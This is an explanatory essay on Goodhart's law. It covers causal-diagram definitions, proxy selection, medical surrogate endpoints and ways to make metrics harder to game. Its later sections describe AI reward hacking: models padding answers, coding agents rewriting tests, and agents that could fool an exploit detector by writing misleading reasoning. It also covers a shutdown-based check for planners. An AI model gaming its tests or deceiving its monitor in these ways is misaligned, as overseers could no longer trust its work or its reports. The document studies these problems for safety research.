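which is highest at 25 units, with five windmills. A builder who relies on the original measurements and puts up nine gets only 9 units in total. A builder who knows about the slowing puts up five. Each then produces half of what the measurements suggested, so the old relation has broken down for this builder too, but there was no mistake.

Both builders experienced a Goodhart effect by the 2018 definition, because the statistical relationship collapsed for both. Mateusz defines a Goodhart failure more narrowly. The change in the target must fall short of what the optimiser expected, and on learning this, the optimiser must see that some other action would have been right. Only the builder with nine windmills had a failure in this sense. The two claims are compatible because a Goodhart effect and a Goodhart failure are different things.

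This makes Mateusz's principle less surprising, since a failure that has to involve both disappointment and regret naturally has some kind of ignorance behind it. Mateusz also allows for failures due to limited computation, when somebody has the relevant facts but can't work out the best action from them. Taken literally, the definition also includes bad luck. A gambler who knows the exact odds, makes a good bet and loses will be disappointed, and will see that another bet would have won. The definition needs to be based on what the optimiser should have done given the right causal diagram, without knowing how the random terms would turn out.

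It also excludes some cases that most people would call Goodhart's law. A school board may know that teachers will inflate some grades and use grades anyway, because every alternative is worse. The grades then become less informative, but the board expected this and has no reason to regret its choice.

### Noise and the direct arrow

The other conflict is about regressional Goodhart. In the 2018 model, the optimiser only selects, and no action affects the noise. Mateusz argues that the noise can't be one of the diagram's random terms, because other variables don't affect those, so it must be a direct connection from the action to the proxy.

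That doesn't follow if the optimiser is selecting. An employer who picks high scorers gets people who were lucky on the test, but hasn't made anybody luckier.

Mateusz's reading is defensible if we reinterpret the diagram so that the action is the choice of applicant, the target is the ability of whoever gets the job, and the proxy is that person's score. Choosing a different applicant changes the score partly through ability and partly through luck, so there is now a path from the action to the proxy that bypasses the target. However, this diagram doesn't distinguish luck from leaked questions, even though they call for different responses.

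*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) represents an exploitable problem as a direct arrow from features such as an answer's length to the reward that a model has learned to give. Changing only the length of a mathematical answer can change the reward substantially, even if the solution is no better. By Garrabrant's definitions, padding an answer to get a higher reward would be causal Goodhart.

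Under Mateusz's definition, the simplest regressional case doesn't count as a failure. An employer who forgets about luck will expect too much of the top scorer, but would still hire the same person after accounting for it. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and noise both follow bell curves, expected quality always rises with the proxy, so they concluded that regressional Goodhart alone could not explain the fall in quality in their experiments. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law, because the measure was imperfect before anybody optimised it and needn't get worse at high scores. The author prefers to keep the name for failures beyond this unavoidable error.

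But ignoring noise can change the choice if some measurements are noisier than others. Suppose, with skill again averaging 0 and having a variance of 1, that one applicant scores 2 on a short test whose noise has a variance of 3, and another scores 1.5 on a long test whose noise has a variance of 0.5. The expected performances are

$$2 \times \frac{1}{1 + 3} = 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.5 \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.5} = 1.$$

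An employer who compares only the scores hires the wrong person and would choose differently after learning how noisy the tests were, so this is a Goodhart failure by Mateusz's definition. The employer knew every arrow and every effect and was wrong only about the size of the random terms. The failure therefore belongs under randomness, where Mateusz put none of Garrabrant's variants.

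## What the diagrams suggest about choosing proxies

Shovelain and Gillen call the choice of a bad proxy "mistargeting", and they consider why anyone would aim at a proxy. Some people are mistaken about what they value. They may pursue money, for example, and then find out that they also wanted plenty of free time. Others approximate on purpose, because aiming at the target directly would be too expensive or difficult. For instance, an AI designer may train a system with a standard measure of classification errors despite caring much more about some errors than others. An AI system can also adopt a proxy of its own, such as making money to use later. Shovelain and Gillen call this inner misalignment if the system pursues the subgoal with enough optimisation power and nothing else in the system restrains it.

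A deliberate approximation is easier to correct than a mistake about values, because the designer can check the system against a more careful measure of errors. Someone who is wrong about what they want would check every proxy against the wrong target.

### The six mitigations

The post lists six ways to reduce the harm:

1. Measure the target itself now and then, even at some expense, and use the results to check the proxies.
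2. Be careful about what each variable is, and split up any that lump several things together.
3. Track many proxies. They can check one another, the optimiser can pick among them at random times, and ideally they form a set that separates the actions from the target.
4. Avoid actions that change the circumstances in unknown or complex ways.
5. Keep improving the model of how the proxy, the target and the actions are related.
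6. Choose proxies that are expensive to interfere with.

Much of this advice is general prudence. Measuring the target makes sense without a diagram, and splitting variables or improving the model is advice on how to draw the diagram in the first place. Shovelain and Gillen warn that the model will always rest on sparse data, since anyone with plenty of data about the target wouldn't use a proxy. One commenter, citing Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*, added that people often avoid rough measurements of the target because they prefer clean, objective data, even when they learn little from it.

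The diagrams do help in deciding how to check a proxy. In the hiring model, a leak that raises every applicant's score equally doesn't change the correlation between score and performance. An employer who follows up on new hires should therefore compare their actual performance with the performance their scores predicted.

Avoiding complicated actions and choosing proxies that are hard to interfere with both make sense in terms of the diagrams' arrows. An action with few effects has fewer ways to reach the proxy or the target unexpectedly, and a proxy that is hard to interfere with has few easy routes leading directly to it. But only the separating set comes with a guarantee. Shovelain and Gillen write that if you know exactly how such a set relates to the target, measuring it is as good as measuring the target, apart from some extra noise, and Goodhart's law no longer applies.

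### The nail factory

John Wentworth had already described a similar idea in his 2019 LessWrong post *Constructing Goodhart*. Garrabrant had asked for a simple model in which optimising an almost-right measure gives worse results than not optimising at all. Random noise, the source of regressional Goodhart, usually isn't enough to cause this.

Wentworth uses the story of a Soviet nail factory whose planners count the nails. In a simplified diagram, everything the factory does affects the economic value of its nails through their number, size and strength. The number is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to order, because extra machines affect value only through the number of nails. It is a bad proxy for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails but also smaller ones. Wentworth concludes that a proxy works if it is a bottleneck, meaning that every path from the inputs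 to the output passes through it.

A proxy that leaves out a path doesn't always do harm. If the factory starts with a mould that makes giant useless nails, a push for more nails also improves their size. But Wentworth expects that most real factories are already at a Pareto optimum, where they can't improve one aspect of the product without making another worse. Pushing for more nails from there has to reduce their size or strength. The total value may still rise for a while if perfectionists had been making too few nails, but it eventually falls.

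### Separating the action from the target

Shovelain and Gillen don't state exactly what "separates" means. The natural reading uses conditional independence. Let $A$ be the action, $V$ the target and $P$ the whole set of proxies. The set separates the action from the target if

$$V \perp A \mid P,$$

so that somebody who already knows the proxies learns nothing more about the target by hearing which action produced them. This has to hold across all the actions under consideration, including whatever people were doing when they learned how the proxies relate to the target. If $g(p)$ is the expected target when the proxies equal $p$, then

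$$E[V \mid do(A = a)] = E[\,g(P) \mid do(A = a)\,],$$

and the optimiser can compare actions by $g(P)$ without measuring the target again.

In the earlier working-hours model, happiness is the square root of money plus the square root of free time. Suppose people can also receive gifts, and two people each have 8 units of money. One worked eight hours for it, has eight hours free and has a happiness of 5.66. The other worked four hours, received the rest as a gift, has twelve hours free and has a happiness of 6.29. Money alone doesn't separate working hours from happiness, because the hours still help predict happiness once you know how much money someone has. Money and free time together do separate them, because those two figures determine happiness.

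Even with a separating set, maximising the proxies themselves can be a mistake. Without gifts, money in this model equals hours worked, so knowing the money means knowing the hours, and money satisfies the condition on its own. But maximising money would still mean working every waking hour. The optimiser has to maximise $g$, which peaks at eight hours, and this is why Shovelain and Gillen require precise knowledge of the relationship.

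A proxy can fail even if it blocks every causal path from the action to the target, as a bottleneck does. In the leaked hiring test, leaking the questions has no effect on anyone's performance, so there is no path to block. Yet a score of 2 predicts a performance of 1 for an honest applicant and 0 for one who gained 2 points from the leak. The score mixes skill with knowledge of the questions, so news of a leak changes what the employer should infer about skill. The same problem arises whenever the action and a hidden cause of the target both affect the proxy. If the employer can find out how many points $K$ each applicant gained from the leak, the expected performance is $(P - K)/2$, where $P$ is now the score, and the score and $K$ together form a separating set.

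### Proxies that actions can raise only through the target

A proxy can also be safe without meeting the separation condition. Suppose a water test gives the true quality plus a random error, $P = V + e$. This test doesn't meet the condition. If the company has just cleaned the water, a mediocre result is more likely to be an unlucky sample, so knowing about the cleaning still helps in interpreting the result.

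But if the company's actions can't affect the error, they can change the result only by changing the water. For any two actions $a$ and $b$,

$$E[P \mid do(a)] - E[P \mid do(b)] = E[V \mid do(a)] - E[V \mid do(b)].$$

An action that raises the average result raises the average quality by the same amount. The 2022 post doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from a child proxy's position in the diagram. The 2025 sequel requires nearly the same arrangement.

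The company needs to know less here than it would with a separating set. It doesn't have to list everything its actions do to the water, because the test also picks up side effects it overlooked, but it must rule out every other route from its actions to the test result. The guarantee is also weaker if the result isn't simply quality plus error. For instance, if the test gives extra credit for very clean samples, the average result could rise because the cleanest water got cleaner while the dirtiest got worse.

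### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied the choice of proxies for decades. It can take years to find out whether a drug prevents deaths, so trials often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. Researchers call the quicker measure a surrogate endpoint, and they call the outcome they care about the true endpoint.

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed a strict definition under which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. To apply this definition, Prentice required the rate of the true endpoint to be independent of the treatment, given the history of the surrogate. This is the separating condition, with the treatment as the action. The surrogate must also carry some information about the true endpoint.

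Whether a measure qualifies as a surrogate depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol-lowering drugs. A risk factor also fails the criterion if a treatment improves it through a pathway irrelevant to the disease, much as leaked questions can raise a test score without improving the student's knowledge.

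The criterion is hard to meet. Prentice considers using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for deaths in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the remaining cancers carry almost no risk of death, but strict enough that screened and unscreened women face the same risk after an advanced diagnosis. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the whole idea, and *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* calls the criterion scientifically sound but impractical for most trials.

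Part of the difficulty is that the criterion is narrower than Prentice's definition. If a treatment can affect a later blood test only by affecting the disease, a change in the result is good evidence of a change in the disease. A noisy test of this kind satisfies the definition but not the criterion, for the same reason as the water test.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested a surrogate that had looked plausible. Survivors of a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent premature heartbeats, and some drugs suppress these. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and randomised only the 1,727 whose irregular beats a drug had suppressed, giving some the active drug and others a placebo. So the proxy had improved, at least initially, in every patient who went on to receive a drug.

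After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final counts as 63 of 755 and 26 of 743.

If premature beats were only a symptom of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have been useless but wouldn't have killed anyone. The extra deaths mean that some path led from the drugs to death, either through the suppression of premature beats or independently of it. The investigators did not know the mechanism. In the preliminary report, there were 33 arrhythmia deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests on the two drugs and 9 on placebo, so the drugs caused more of the events that doctors had hoped to prevent.

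*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named a related possibility the "surrogate paradox": a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the true endpoint, but the treatment makes the true endpoint worse. The paper showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several established criteria. *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions* (Ju and Geng, 2010) attributes the paradox to hidden common causes of the surrogate and the endpoint, which play the same role as skill in the hiring test.

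Averages can also produce the paradox, even if the surrogate separates the treatment from the endpoint. Suppose patients with a surrogate level of 0, 1 or 3 have health of 0, 8 or 10, respectively. Without treatment, all patients are at level 1. The treatment lowers half of them to 0 and raises the other half to 3. The average surrogate level rises from 1 to 1.5, but average health falls from 8 to 5.

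Luo, Cai and Geng (2019), in *Criteria for Multiple Surrogates*, avoid this by setting conditions on the whole distribution of the surrogates. They point out that a treatment often affects an endpoint through several paths, which a single surrogate can't block, and give criteria for using several together. Money and free time are a simple case of this.

### Making proxies harder to game

Unlike a drug acting on a surrogate, employees and students deliberately try to improve their scores. In a comment on the 2022 post, Manheim suggested secrecy, randomisation and post-hoc specification as further mitigations. Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) discusses these strategies and their drawbacks, along with diversification (using more metrics).

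Diversifying the metrics covers parts of the target that the existing ones omit. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's assessment, then science, art and physical education don't count at all. Adding even a rough measure of time spent in art classes reduces the pressure to cut them. In the diagram, this brings the school's metrics closer to forming a separating set.

But Manheim warns that extra metrics don't help if people can exploit them all in the same way, as when students who cheat are tested in more subjects. In the hiring model, an applicant who honestly scores 2 will average 1 on a second test of the same kind. An applicant who scores 2 because leaked questions added 2 points will average 0 on a secure second test, but 2 if its questions have also leaked. The leaked second test therefore makes the cheat look better than the honest applicant.

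The other three strategies make it harder to influence the proxy except through the target. People can't prepare for a metric they don't know about. They may work it out from who receives the rewards, though, so secrecy is most useful for a metric that is used only once. Giving random weights to several known metrics makes gaming any one of them less worthwhile, but it also makes the rewards depend partly on chance. With post-hoc specification, the organiser chooses the weights after everybody has acted and can discard a metric that people have gamed, but this delays feedback and can seem unfair.

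Shovelain welcomed secrecy and randomisation but was less sure about post-hoc specification, and did not say why. The post had already recommended picking proxies at random times. Manheim's paper includes one possible reason for doubt, that discretion over the metric gives whoever chooses it an opportunity for corruption.

Manheim also suggests not maximising the metric, for example by paying sales staff a bonus once they reach a set figure. This would help in the working-hours model if the person stopped near eight hours. But a limit can also become a target. When regulators capped the working hours of flight crews, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as possible.

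Manheim conceded that such strategies don't always apply to AI systems, because training can expose a proxy's weaknesses very thoroughly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that language models learn to pad their answers because length is easier to produce than better reasoning. Coding agents are often rewarded for passing automated tests. The test result is a child of the program's correctness, which makes it a good proxy until an agent finds that it can rewrite the tests.

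Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, used a dataset containing 3,632 runs in which agents earned the reward for a command-line task through an exploit. The dataset's creators had prompted the agents to look for exploits, so the number doesn't measure how often agents would do this unprompted. Belenky and colleagues trained a small model to detect the exploits. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 83% of them when it could read the agents' written reasoning, but a version trained without that reasoning caught only 23%. The detector's verdict is itself a proxy for honest work. If it relies on what an agent writes about its own actions, the agent could easily interfere with it by writing something else.

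### Keeping part of the goal for validation

Gillen's *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025) returns to the problem of checking proxies. It doesn't mention the 2022 post, but it turns the advice that proxies should validate each other into a procedure for an AI system that makes plans. It borrows from machine learning, where researchers hold back some of their data and test the finished model on it. If the model does well on data it wasn't optimised for, it has probably learned something general.

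Gillen proposes describing a goal in many overlapping ways, giving the planner only some of the descriptions, and using the rest to check its plan. Someone who wants coffee might ask for a hot cup within five minutes and hold back the condition that making it shouldn't be very noisy. If the plan is extremely noisy, something is probably wrong with the request. The overlap matters because the proxies given to the planner must cover everything important even though others are held back.

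The held-back descriptions are like a second hiring test whose questions haven't leaked, and they can lose their value in similar ways. If the designers keep rewording the goal until a plan passes, they have in effect optimised for the check. A planner that has information about the check will search for a way around it.

Gillen suggests giving such a planner a conditional goal, which is to pursue the stated goal if its description is correct and otherwise to shut down. The agent first works out what plan it would make for the stated goal alone, ignoring the check, and then checks that plan. It must treat the result as a fact to discover. Gillen compares this to a patient who doesn't tamper with a medical test, because the result determines what to do next. Gillen admits that this kind of belief could be very hard to build into an advanced AI system. As a precaution, designers could make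 the agent value shutdown more, so that if it did rig the check, it would rig it in favour of shutting down.

One commenter doubted the medical comparison, because the patient already wants to be healthy, while the agent may not want what its designers want. Gillen replied that the conditional goal gives the agent a reason to want an accurate result. Another commenter objected that checks based on how people expect a solution to look would reject good plans that nobody had thought of. Gillen answered that the held-back conditions should contain only things that people actually want, but conceded that the post may have put too much emphasis on checking for what they expect.
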